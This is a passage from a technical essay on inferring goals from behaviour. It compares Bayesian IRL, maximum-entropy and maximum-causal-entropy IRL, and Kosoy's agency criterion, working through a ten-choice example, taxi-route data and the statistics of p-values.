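| Last | 0.0017 | 1.76 | 1/32 | 0.018 |
| Copy | 0.281 | 288 | 1/8,192 | 0.012 |

The result depends on $\beta$. A higher $\beta$ assumes a more competent agent, so the stray L counts more strongly against Count. At $\beta = 5$, an L has a probability of only 0.7% under Count, and Constant overtakes Count, with a posterior of 0.462 to Count's 0.373.

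Copy has by far the highest likelihood, and only its small prior weight keeps it from having the highest posterior probability. This is partly because it fits all ten choices, while Count fits nine. Using optimal Q-values also raises Copy's likelihood a great deal. Copy gives no reward for a partial match, yet at the first choice $Q^*$ is 1 for R and 0 for L, because $Q^*$ is computed on the assumption that the agent will get the other nine choices right. The agent therefore acts at every step as if the full point depended on that step alone, and matches with probability 0.881 each time, although it completes the sequence in only 28% of runs.

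An agent that expected to make mistakes would have less reason to start well. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe's *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2006) uses a softmax of this kind, in which the value of a state is the expected result of continuing with the noisy policy. Under Copy, a correct first choice is then worth only 0.043 points, because the agent will probably make a mistake later. The agent makes that choice correctly with probability 0.52 and becomes more likely to choose correctly as the end approaches. Copy's likelihood ratio falls from 288 to 22.9. The ratios for Count and Last don't change, because under those utilities a later mistake loses the same number of points whatever the agent does now. Count's posterior rises slightly, to 0.814.

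So two models that could both be called "noisy maximizers" can differ by a factor of more than ten on the same behavior. The difference is largest for goals that give a reward only if the agent makes many correct choices in a row.

### PolicyWalk

Four candidates are few enough to score one by one. A reward function with a separate number for each of 1,000 states leaves too many possibilities for this, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from the posterior. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. Such methods take a random walk through the possibilities and, in the long run, visit each one in proportion to its probability. PolicyWalk works as follows.

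1. Pick a random reward vector $R$ from a grid of points with spacing $\delta$, and compute its optimal policy $\pi$.
2. Pick a neighboring grid point $\tilde R$ at random.
3. Compute the Q-values of $\pi$ under $\tilde R$. This is cheap, because with the policy held fixed they are linear in the rewards.
4. Check whether some action in some state now beats the action that $\pi$ takes there. If so, $\pi$ is no longer optimal, and the algorithm updates it by policy iteration, a standard planning method, starting from the old policy. A small change in the rewards usually changes the policy only slightly, so a few rounds suffice.
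5. Move to $\tilde R$ if it has a higher posterior probability than $R$. If it has a lower one, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, and otherwise stay at $R$.
6. Return to step 2.

The average of the sampled reward vectors estimates the posterior mean. Steps 3 and 4 save computation, since a simpler sampler would solve the whole planning problem again for every proposed reward.

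Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with $N$ states and a uniform prior, PolicyWalk converges in a number of steps proportional to $N^2$, provided that $R_{\max}$ shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. They consider this condition harmless because one can scale the rewards back up afterwards without changing the optimal policy. But scaling down the rewards while keeping $\beta$ fixed also makes the modelled agent's choices more random. Under the condition, the factor $e^{\beta\sum Q^*}$ can't vary between reward functions by more than a fixed ratio, however large $N$ is. The proof therefore covers cases where the data have limited power to distinguish between reward functions. If $\beta$ rises to compensate for the smaller rewards, the bound on the number of steps grows exponentially with $N$.

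Ramachandran and Amir's main experiment used random Markov decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states and rewards drawn from a Gaussian distribution. They simulated two imperfect agents in each. The first learned by trial and error until its policy was reasonably close to optimal. The second maximized its expected reward over slightly fewer future steps than it needed. They then compared PolicyWalk, using a uniform prior, with Ng and Russell's algorithm on two measures: the distance between the inferred and true rewards, and the value lost by following the policy that is optimal for the inferred rewards. They report that PolicyWalk did substantially better on both, but they give the results as graphs without exact figures.

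The simulated agents did not make independent softmax errors. The second agent would tend to repeat its mistake whenever it returned to the same state. The method's success with them suggests that the error model doesn't have to be exactly right. However, the comparison was not very demanding, because the algorithm it was compared with was designed for agents that make no mistakes.

In a 16-state problem, they also compared samples from the posterior with the rewards that had produced the same trajectory in their simulations, and the two sets of points looked similar. A last experiment tested whether background knowledge improves the estimates. It used computer-generated adventure games in which an agent searches a dungeon for treasure. Similar situations in these games tend to have similar rewards. For instance, once the agent has the treasure, it no longer matters whether the door is locked.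 A prior taken from a physical model of magnets, which links the rewards of neighboring states, gave clearly better estimates than uniform or Gaussian priors.

### The mean or the most probable reward

Acting on the posterior usually requires a single reward function, and Ramachandran and Amir recommend the posterior mean. A fixed policy's expected value is linear in the rewards, so its average over the posterior equals the policy's value under the mean reward. If the posterior is right, the policy that is optimal for the mean reward therefore loses the least value on average. Ramachandran and Amir advise against the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, which is the most probable reward function, because the posterior usually has several peaks and the highest may not represent the rest.

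Choi and Kim argue the opposite. They describe a chain of five states where one action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with 0.4, and the other takes it to the leftmost state. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, and the optimal policy is to try to move right everywhere. The observer sees the optimal action in every state, knows the three middle rewards, and has to estimate only the two at the ends. Still, the policy that is optimal for the posterior mean keeps the agent at the left end once it gets there. Under a uniform prior, it also sends the agent back there from the second state. The MAP estimate gives the correct policy in both cases.

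The mean goes wrong because it averages over all possible rewards, including those under which the demonstrated actions were mistakes. The softmax makes these rewards less probable without excluding them, and here they shift the average enough to change which policy is best. Choi and Kim stress that this happens even though they centered the prior on the true rewards. However, they also restrict rewards to between 0 and 1, and a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 is nearly flat over that range. After the restriction, the prior means are about 0.47 and 0.54, while the true rewards are 0.1 and 1. The two rewards are therefore nearly equal on average under the prior, and five observations aren't enough to correct this.

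An estimate whose best sequence differs from the demonstrations isn't always wrong, either. In the ten-choice example, the MAP estimate is Count, whose best sequence is ten Rs. The posterior mean is a mixture of the four utilities, with about 80% of the weight on Count, and its best sequence is also ten Rs. Both sequences have an R at the eighth choice, where the agent chose L, and this is correct if the L was a mistake.

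Choi and Kim also compared the estimates in grid worlds, using ten trajectories of 50 steps each. Their table shows mixed results, although they describe MAP as consistently better. With the correct Gaussian prior, MAP won every comparison. In a $24 \times 24$ grid with 36 reward parameters, its policy lost 0.16 units of value, while the policy from the posterior mean lost 2.21. The other margins were small. With a uniform prior, the mean was closer to the true parameters in all four comparisons, and in one its policy also lost much less value than MAP's (0.35 versus 1.63).

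MAP's advantage over the posterior mean was clearer in a simulated car race. The expert driver mainly wanted to reach the goal (weight 1) and slightly preferred high speed (weight 0.1). Both methods overestimated the weight on high speed, at 0.32 for the posterior mean and 0.29 for MAP. The expert reached the goal in about 20 steps, the MAP policy in 25, and the posterior-mean policy in 33 because it spent more time driving fast around the track. For a driver who preferred low speed, both methods recovered suitable weights.

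### A test against human judgment

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether a softmax likelihood predicts the conclusions people draw when they infer goals from behavior. Participants watched animated dots move through simple mazes and were told that the dots were intelligent aliens. In the first experiment, 16 people saw 99 short animations that stopped partway, and rated how likely the alien was to be heading for each of three marked goals. In the second, another 16 saw longer paths and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw an alien reach its goal from several starting places, then predicted its route from a new one.

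In the model, the alien prefers shorter routes to its goal, and $\beta$ controls how strong that preference is. Baker and colleagues combined this model with different assumptions about goals and measured how well each version correlated with people's ratings. They also included a rule of thumb based only on the alien's latest move.

| Assumption about the goal | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
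|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| The goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| There can be a subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Only the latest move matters | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best versions predict people's judgments very closely, including some subtle ones. For example, people become less confident that the alien wants goal B if it walks around a wall with a gap that offers a shortcut to B, but not if it takes the same path around a solid wall. The likelihood produces this effect because a detour is improbable only if a shorter route was available. The rule of thumb does almost as well overall in the first experiment, but it fails when the latest move fits two goals equally well and the earlier path favors one.

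Ramachandran and Amir's model has a single unchanging reward function, so it is closest to the version with one fixed goal. That version, which could explain a change of direction only as noise, did worst in all three experiments. In the first experiment it fit best at $\beta = 0.5$, while the version with changing goals fit best at $\beta = 2$. So $\beta$ can be low even when the agent made few mistakes, because the observer left the right goal off the list.

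The animations had no independently known goals, so the experiments show how people judge goals but not how often they are right. However, Baker and colleagues calculated how probable each version made the aliens' movements. The version with changing goals made them most probable in the first two experiments, and the version with subgoals did in the third. In each experiment, the same version also best matched the participants' ratings.

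## Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Maximum-entropy IRL starts with the average features of the agent's behavior, which the observer can measure, and assumes as little as possible beyond them. The result is a model of the agent as a noisy maximizer, which differs slightly from the model of the agent's mistakes that Bayesian IRL assumes at the start.

### Matching features

A feature is a number that describes one step of behavior, such as the miles driven on a highway or whether the driver turned left. Summing the features along a trajectory $\tau$ gives its feature counts $f(\tau)$. Suppose that the agent's total reward is a weighted sum of these counts, $\theta\cdot f(\tau)$, with unknown weights $\theta$. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) builds on an idea by Abbeel and Ng, who in 2004 looked for behavior whose average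 counts equal the agent's average $\tilde f$:

$$\sum_\tau P(\tau)\,f(\tau) = \tilde f.$$

Because the reward is linear in the features, any behavior that satisfies this equation gets the same average reward as the agent's behavior. This holds for any weights, so the observer doesn't need to know the true ones.

However, many distributions over trajectories satisfy the equation. In the ten-choice example, suppose the number of Rs is the only feature and its observed average is 9. An agent would match this average if it always played RRRRRRRLRR, if it played ten Rs in 90% of runs and ten Ls in the other 10%, or if it chose R independently at each step with probability 0.9.

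Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the greatest entropy. Entropy is the average of $-\log P(\tau)$ and measures how uncertain the outcome is. Always playing the same sequence has zero entropy, while choosing R independently with probability 0.9 at each of ten steps has 4.69 bits, the most possible with an average of 9 Rs. Any other distribution would favor some sequences over others for reasons unrelated to the number of Rs.

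*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) mentions a justification for the maximum-entropy distribution based on prediction. Suppose an adversary may pick any true distribution with the right feature averages, and the predictor's loss is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to what happened. The maximum-entropy distribution minimizes the worst-case expected loss. In the example, the loss depends only on the number of Rs, so a predictor who uses probability 0.9 has an average loss of 4.69 bits whatever the adversary does. This is a good reason to predict with the distribution, but it isn't evidence that agents choose this way.

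### The exponential form

The method of Lagrange multipliers finds the maximum by adding each constraint to the objective with an adjustable weight. Here the constraints are that the features match and that the probabilities sum to 1:

$$-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau) + \theta\cdot\left(\sum_\tau P(\tau)f(\tau)-\tilde f\right) + \mu\left(\sum_\tau P(\tau)-1\right).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to one $P(\tau)$ to zero gives

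$$-\log P(\tau) - 1 + \theta\cdot f(\tau) + \mu = 0,$$

so $P(\tau)$ equals $e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}$ times a factor that is the same for every trajectory. That factor has to make the probabilities sum to 1, which gives

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau')}.$$

The multipliers $\theta$ act as reward weights. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory $e$ times as probable. There is no separate inverse temperature $\beta$, because doubling it would have the same effect as doubling all the weights.

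To fit $\theta$, take the average log-likelihood of the observed trajectories and its gradient:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \theta\cdot\tilde f - \log Z(\theta), \qquad \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\tau P(\tau)f(\tau).$$

The gradient of the log-likelihood is the observed feature counts minus the counts expected under the model, so it is zero when the two match. Maximizing the likelihood within the exponential family therefore solves the original entropy problem. The log-likelihood also has no local maxima below the global maximum, whereas Ziebart and colleagues warn that likelihoods built on optimal Q-values can have several.

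In the example, the expected number of Rs under the model is $10e^\theta/(1+e^\theta)$. At $\theta=0$ this is 5, so the gradient is $9-5=4$ and the weight should rise. At $\theta=2$ the expected number is 8.81, and at $\theta=\ln 9\approx 2.197$ it equals the observed 9. At this weight, the observed sequence has probability $0.9^9\times 0.1=0.0387$, which is 39.7 times its probability under uniformly random choice.

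The only observed run ended in R, so the model can match the Last feature only by always ending in R, which no finite weight achieves. Copy's weight also grows without limit. As it grows, the probability that the model plays RRRRRRRLRR approaches 1 and the likelihood ratio approaches 1,024, so an observer who includes Copy among the features will find that it fits best. Ziebart and colleagues trained their model with a procedure that tends to keep weights small. They justify this on the grounds that averages from limited data are uncertain. The procedure can keep Copy's weight finite, but it doesn't penalize Copy for being complicated.

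### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues developed the method to model how drivers choose routes. They collected GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They divided the data into about 13,000 trips and dropped roughly 30% of them as too short, too noisy or too full of loops. They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and kept 7,403 for testing.

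The environment was the road network around Pittsburgh, with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions between them as actions. The 22 features were the number of miles of a route in each category of road type, speed and number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that drivers weigh these features the same way wherever they are going, so trips to different destinations could all be used to estimate one set of weights.

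They compared four ways of predicting a route from its start and destination. One picked the fastest route. Another, maximum margin planning, looks for weights that make the observed routes better than the alternatives by a clear margin. A third used the softmax on optimal Q-values from Bayesian IRL, but without a posterior over rewards. They tested both the most probable route under this third model and the route with the highest total reward under its weights.

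| Prediction | Average distance shared with the real route | Routes at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Softmax on optimal Q-values: most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Softmax on optimal Q-values: cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

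Ziebart and colleagues report that all the improvements are statistically significant at the 1% level, but the gain over the Bayesian IRL likelihood is only one to two percentage points of shared distance. The difference in log probability looks larger. If the logarithms are natural, the maximum-entropy model makes a typical route about 2.9 times as probable. But the paper is inconsistent about whether these log probabilities are for the training routes or the withheld ones. Ziebart and colleagues also trained their model on a limited class of reasonably good routes to save time. If they calculated its probabilities within that class too, part of the advantage comes from having fewer routes to spread probability over.

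"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" illustrates the model's advantage over a softmax on optimal Q-values with a map of three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The softmax splits the probability evenly between the two options at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. Its probabilities change on the way back from B to A, because the routes branch in different places. In general, the softmax gives too little probability to routes that pass through many junctions, and the route with the highest reward may not be the most probable.

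Counting routes has a drawback too, because the probabilities depend on how the map divides roads into routes. If the city adds a parallel lane to the separate route and the map lists it as a fourth route, the maximum-entropy model raises the probability of going that way from one third to one half, though the driver's options have hardly changed.

The model can also infer where a driver is heading. After a driver has traveled from A to B, the probability of a destination $d$ is

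$$P(d\,|\,A\to B) \propto P(d)\,\frac{Z(B\to d)}{Z(A\to d)},$$

where $Z(A\to d)$ sums $e^{\theta\cdot f}$ over all routes from A to $d$. The ratio is small if B is a poor place to pass through on the way to $d$. In one illustration with five possible destinations, a driver who heads west almost rules out the three in the east. The partial route doesn't distinguish well between the remaining two, so the prior mostly decides between them.

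### When outcomes are random

On a road map, a driver who turns left goes left. If actions have random outcomes, the probability of a trajectory also depends on luck. Ziebart and colleagues handled this in 2008 by multiplying the exponential form by the transition probabilities:

$$P(\tau) \propto e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}\prod_t T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t).$$

They presented this as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behavior. Outside those cases, its predictions can be badly wrong. Gleave and Toyer describe an agent that can take a long, safe path to its goal or a shortcut that fails half the time. If the total reward is 0 for the safe path, 1 for a successful shortcut and −100 for a failed one, the formula gives the three trajectories weights of $1$, $0.5e\approx 1.36$ and practically zero. It therefore predicts that the agent takes the shortcut successfully 58% of the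 time and almost never fails. No policy can do this, because the shortcut fails half the time. Taking the shortcut also has an expected reward of −49.5.

If the penalty for failure were only −1, the predicted share of shortcuts would be 61%. Making failure a hundred times worse therefore hardly changes the prediction, so an observer who sees the agent avoid the shortcut learns almost nothing about how bad failure would be.

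Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a derivation that helps to locate the error. Among the distributions that match the features, the 2008 formula gives the one closest, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to a reference that weights trajectories by their transition probabilities alone. For trajectories of equal length, this reference corresponds to an agent that acts uniformly at random. But the minimization covers every distribution over trajectories, including those that change the shortcut's odds of success. The resulting distribution can make success more likely than the environment allows if the reward is high enough to outweigh the added divergence.

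Snoswell and colleagues also found that the published algorithm computes the expected features only approximately. Ziebart confirmed this to them. In their experiments, an exact algorithm recovered rewards better.

### Maximum causal entropy

The repair is to let the agent choose its actions but not its luck. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, maximize the causal entropy

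$$H(A\|S) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t|s_t)\right]$$

over policies that match the observed features, with the transition probabilities fixed. Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, his thesis, develops the principle for games with several players as well. "Causal" means that each action can depend only on states the agent has already seen, as *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains in a recent application. Ordinary conditional entropy would let an action depend on later states too, as if the agent knew how its gamble would turn out.

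The right quantity to maximize is causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices. The entropy of whole trajectories also includes the randomness of the environment, so actions with unpredictable results would add what *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls "bonus entropy".

Lagrange multipliers again turn the feature constraint into a reward. For fixed weights, the policy has to maximize expected reward plus causal entropy. With $\beta$ written out separately, the agent maximizes reward plus $1/\beta$ times the entropy. At the last step this is easy to solve. The best distribution over actions is proportional to $e^{\beta R(s,a)}$, by the same derivative as before, and the value it achieves is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a e^{\beta R(s,a)}$. Working backwards one step at a time gives the soft Bellman equations:

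$$Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,V^{\text{soft}}(s'),$$

$$V^{\text{soft}}(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a e^{\beta Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a|s) = e^{\beta\,[Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)-V^{\text{soft}}(s)]}.$$

At the last step there is no next state, so $Q^{\text{soft}}$ equals the reward. Replacing the logarithm of the sum with a maximum gives the ordinary Bellman equations, which planners use to compute optimal policies. The soft equations approach the ordinary ones as $\beta$ grows. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows with an exact formula that even an observer who knows the soft policy perfectly can't recover the reward uniquely.

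The first equation corrects the shortcut's value by averaging the values of the possible next states. The shortcut is then worth −49.5, and the agent takes it about three times in $10^{22}$ at $\beta=1$. The 2008 algorithm averages the exponentials of those values and then takes the logarithm, which makes the shortcut worth 0.31, slightly more than the safe path. If every action has a single certain outcome, there is nothing to average and the two calculations agree. In that case the causal model is identical to the 2008 one, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes.

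Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey prove that the causal model keeps the worst-case prediction guarantee when states are revealed one at a time. They also tested it on a simulated helicopter, using five 100-step flights from a controller that tried to hover but made random errors. Maximum margin planning learned poor controls from these flights because no cost function makes them optimal. The best controller for the costs that the causal model learned did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better, because it could pursue the inferred goal without repeating the errors.

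### The backward and forward passes

Fitting the weights requires the model's expected features. Summing over every possible trajectory to compute them would take too long, so the algorithm makes two passes through the time steps instead.

The backward pass uses the soft Bellman equations to compute the policy from the last step to the first. In Copy at $\beta=2$, if the first nine choices were right, the last is worth 1 if it matches and 0 otherwise, so the agent gets it right with probability 0.881. The position before that last choice is worth $\frac12\ln(e^2+1)=1.063$. If the agent has already made a mistake, it can't earn any reward, but the entropy of its last choice is still worth $\frac12\ln 2=0.347$. So if the first eight choices were right, getting the ninth right is worth 0.717 more than getting it wrong, and the agent gets it right with probability 0.807. At the first choice the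 difference is only 0.006, and the agent plays R with probability 0.503.

The forward pass starts with the probabilities $D_1(s)$ of the initial states and computes where the policy leads:

$$D_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} D_t(s)\,\pi(a|s)\,T(s'|s,a).$$

In the Copy example, the agent is still on track with probability 0.503 after one choice, 0.037 after five and 0.007 after ten. Multiplying the features at each step by these probabilities and adding the results gives the expected feature total. The algorithm subtracts this from the observed total, adjusts the reward weights in the direction of the difference and repeats from the backward pass.

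When transitions are random, this procedure can give misleading results from a small set of demonstrations. The observed totals partly reflect luck, which the fitted weights may represent as a preference. Gleave and Toyer note that the procedure matches maximum likelihood exactly only if the demonstrations reproduce the transition probabilities. They add that the reward can be a nonlinear function, such as a neural network, although the argument from matched features then no longer applies.

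### The ten choices at β = 2

Classical maximum-entropy IRL fits weights and returns a single reward function. It has no prior over goals, so it can't by itself compare Count with Copy. Adding the prior from the earlier sections and fixing $\beta$ at 2 makes the comparison possible.

| Utility | Likelihood ratio, maximum entropy | Likelihood ratio, Bayesian IRL | Prior weight | Posterior, maximum entropy |
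|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.167 |
| Count | 38.9 | 38.9 | 1/16 | 0.814 |
| Last | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1/32 | 0.018 |
| Copy | 7.3 | 288 | 1/8,192 | 0.0003 |

The two models differ only on Copy, and the exponential form shows why. Copy gives the target sequence $e^2\approx 7.4$ times the weight of any other, but there are 1,023 others, so the agent produces it in only 0.7% of runs. With optimal Q-values, which ignore later mistakes, the figure is 28%. Soft values account for those mistakes. They also include the entropy the agent would have to give up to stay on the target sequence, which is why the ratio is even lower than the 22.9 from the noisy policy that Baker and colleagues used in 2006.

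Cao and colleagues suggest that the exponential form over trajectories tacitly assumes a myopic agent, which considers only the immediate reward. They compare it with an agent that discounts future rewards over an infinite horizon. The myopic description doesn't fit the case of ten undiscounted choices, because a myopic agent with Copy as its goal would make the first nine choices at random, and the likelihood ratio would be 1.76.

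The difference matters more when the agent repeats itself. With a faulty button that turns every eighth choice into an L, Bayesian IRL came to prefer Copy after four runs. Under the maximum-entropy model at $\beta=2$, each further run of the same sequence favors Count over Copy by a factor of 5.3. An agent this error-prone would rarely copy a sequence of ten correctly, so its success is evidence against the combination of Copy and $\beta=2$. If the observer also estimates $\beta$, the result can reverse, because each run favors Copy for any fixed $\beta$ above about 3.3.

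## The agency criterion read as a likelihood

Kosoy's rule, $\Pr[U] \propto 2^{-K(U)}/p(U)$, has $1/p(U)$ where Bayes' rule has a likelihood. For Count, $1/p(U)$ is $1{,}024/11 = 93.1$, while both noisy-maximizer models gave a likelihood ratio of 38.9 at $\beta=2$. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the agent's policy under the goal divided by its probability under $\xi$, so we can compare the two numbers only if $1/p(U)$ is also such a ratio under some model of behavior. The derivations below are not Kosoy's.

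### An agent that reaches a threshold

Imagine a process that draws policies from $\xi$, discards every policy whose value under $U$ is below some threshold $t$, and keeps the first one that passes. The probability that it produces policy $\pi$ is

$$P(\pi\,|\,U,t) = \frac{\xi(\pi)}{\Pr_{\pi'\sim\xi}[U(\pi')\geq t]} \quad\text{if } U(\pi)\geq t, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The observer doesn't know the threshold $t$. In the ten-choice example, a threshold of 0 under Count allows all 1,024 sequences, so RRRRRRRLRR has probability 1/1,024. A threshold of 8 leaves 56 sequences and gives it probability 1/56, and a threshold of 9 leaves 11 and gives it 1/11. At a threshold of 10 its probability is zero, because it has only nine Rs.

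The same happens for any utility function. Raising $t$ shrinks the denominator and makes the agent's policy $\pi^*$ more probable, until $t$ passes the value that the agent achieved. The best threshold is therefore $t = U(\pi^*)$, and

$$\max_t P(\pi^*\,|\,U,t) = \frac{\xi(\pi^*)}{p(U)}.$$

The numerator $\xi(\pi^*)$ is the same for every candidate goal, so it cancels when we compare goals. Multiplying by the prior $2^{-K(U)}$ then gives exactly Kosoy's rule.

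Statisticians call this a profile likelihood, because the observer sets a parameter of no direct interest, here the threshold, to the value that fits best. A Bayesian would instead put a prior on the threshold and average over it. With a uniform prior over the values that $U$ can take, Count has eleven possible thresholds, from 0 to 10, and its average likelihood ratio is 11.5, down from 93.1. Copy's ratio falls from 1,024 to 512.5, Last's falls from 2 to 1.5, and Constant's stays at 1 because it has only one threshold. Count's posterior drops from 0.894 to 0.542, and Constant's rises from 0.077 to 0.376.

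The numbers depend on the prior on thresholds. A prior that put all its weight on 9 would restore Count's 93.1, but an observer would have no reason to choose it before seeing nine Rs.

### Probabilities that sum to more than 1

For any given goal, the probabilities of all the policies an agent might follow have to sum to 1. Each threshold model satisfies this, but the profile likelihood doesn't, because it gives every policy the threshold that suits it best. Write $p_\pi(U)$ for the probability that a random policy does at least as well as $\pi$. The sum is then

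$$Z(U) = \sum_\pi \frac{\xi(\pi)}{p_\pi(U)}.$$

Suppose there are $N$ equally likely policies and no two have the same value. The policy with rank $r$ has $p_\pi(U) = r/N$, so it contributes $(1/N)/(r/N) = 1/r$, and

$$Z(U) = 1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1N = H_N,$$

the $N$th harmonic number. For 1,024 policies it is 7.51. Because it is the same for every such utility function, dividing by it doesn't affect the comparison between goals.

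After the division, the policy with rank $r$ has probability $1/(7.51\,r)$. This is Zipf's law, best known from languages, where the second most common word tends to appear about half as often as the most common one, and the third most common about a third as often. The best policy has a probability of 13%, and the best 24 together have about half of the total probability.

With ties, the sum depends on the utility function. Under Last, the 512 sequences that share the top value contribute $512/512$ to the sum and the other 512 contribute $512/1{,}024$, so $Z = 1.5$. The same calculation for all four utilities gives these results.

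| Utility | $Z(U)$ | $1/p(U)$ | Normalized ratio | Posterior under Kosoy's rule | Posterior after normalizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.077 | 0.274 |
| Count | 4.76 | 93.1 | 19.6 | 0.894 | 0.669 |
| Last | 1.5 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.010 | 0.023 |
| Copy | 2.0 | 1,024 | 512 | 0.019 | 0.034 |

Count loses the most because it sorts the sequences into eleven levels, while the others have one or two. Because Kosoy's rule omits the normalizer, her posterior is the one a Bayesian would get from the normalized model with the prior $2^{-K(U)}Z(U)$ in place of $2^{-K(U)}$. This prior favors goals that make fine distinctions between policies. For Count the bonus is $\log_2 4.76 = 2.25$ bits, more than half of its 4-bit code length.

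The bonus grows slowly with the length of the behavior. If we go down the ranking from the best policy, each term of the sum is a policy's probability divided by the total probability of the policies that do at least as well. Comparing the sum with the area under the curve $1/x$ gives

$$Z(U) \leq 1 + \ln\frac{1}{q},$$

where $q$ is the probability that $\xi$ gives to the policies that are optimal for $U$. With 1,000 left-or-right choices and a uniform $\xi$, $q$ is at least $2^{-1000}$, so $Z$ is at most 694 and the bonus at most 9.4 bits. That could still reverse a close contest, but it is small next to agency scores in the hundreds of bits.

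The bound does not guarantee a finite sum if $q$ is zero. Suppose each policy is a biased coin that plays R with a fixed probability $\theta$ at every step, and $\xi$ draws $\theta$ uniformly between 0 and 1. Count's expected value is $10\theta$, and a random coin does at least as well with probability $1-\theta$. The sum becomes the integral of $1/(1-\theta)$ from 0 to 1, which is infinite. The integral is also infinite whenever the policies' values have a continuous distribution under $\xi$. Kosoy's formula still ranks the goals then, since $1/p(U)$ is finite for the observed agent, but no probability distribution over policies is proportional to $\xi(\pi)/p_\pi(U)$.

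Even where the normalized model exists, it describes a rather poor agent. Under Count, it predicts five or fewer Rs in 17% of runs, whereas a noisy maximizer with $\beta = 2$ does that badly in only 0.4%. Because the model puts more probability on poor performance, it puts less on nine Rs, so Count's normalized ratio is only half of the noisy maximizer's 38.9.

### The tail probability is a p-value

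A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, assuming that a null hypothesis is true. The tail probability $p(U)$ is a p-value whose null hypothesis is that the agent's policy was drawn at random from $\xi$. $U$ measures how extreme the policy is. Count's p-value is $11/1{,}024 = 0.0107$. Among the candidate goals, Constant corresponds to the null hypothesis, because an agent indifferent between all outcomes might as well draw its policy at random.

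Kosoy's rule therefore turns a p-value of 0.01 into odds of 100 to 1 against the null hypothesis, before the prior is applied. Statisticians have warned against this step for decades. Sellke, Bayarri and Berger's *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses* (2001) illustrates the problem with simulated tests of experimental drugs, half of which have no effect. Among the drugs with a p-value of about 0.01, at least 7% are ineffective, and typically about 15%. Odds of 100 to 1 would put the share at about 1%.

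The error comes from replacing what happened with a larger event. An observed p-value of 0.01 means that the result was exactly this extreme, but the calculation treats it as "at least this extreme". In the ten-choice example, the tail for Count includes ten Rs, which the agent didn't play. A good model of an agent that wants Rs makes ten Rs especially likely, so part of the tail's probability under that model comes from this unobserved sequence.

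To correct for this, Sellke and colleagues ask how probable each p-value would be if the null hypothesis were false. Small p-values should then be more common than large ones, and they consider densities of the form $\kappa p^{\kappa-1}$ with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. Choosing the $\kappa$ that fits the observed p-value best gives a likelihood ratio of

$$\frac{1}{-e\,p\ln p} \qquad\text{for } p < 1/e.$$

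At $p = 0.01$ this is about 8 rather than 100, and for Count it is 7.55 rather than 93.1. Count's tail is a sum of binomial probabilities. Berger and Delampady (1987) had already examined this case in *Testing Precise Hypotheses*, and found that, for wide classes of priors, the odds in favor of the null hypothesis must be much higher than the p-value.

Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, consider even this formula, the Vovk–Sellke bound, overoptimistic because it uses a $\kappa$ chosen after seeing the p-value. They study which functions convert p-values into evidence without this hindsight. The resulting number, called an e-value, must have an average of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Likelihood ratios meet this requirement because the average of $P(\pi|U)/\xi(\pi)$ over policies drawn from $\xi$ is the sum of the $P(\pi|U)$, which is 1. For $1/p(U)$ the same average is $Z(U)$,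 so the normalization problem and the p-value problem are the same.

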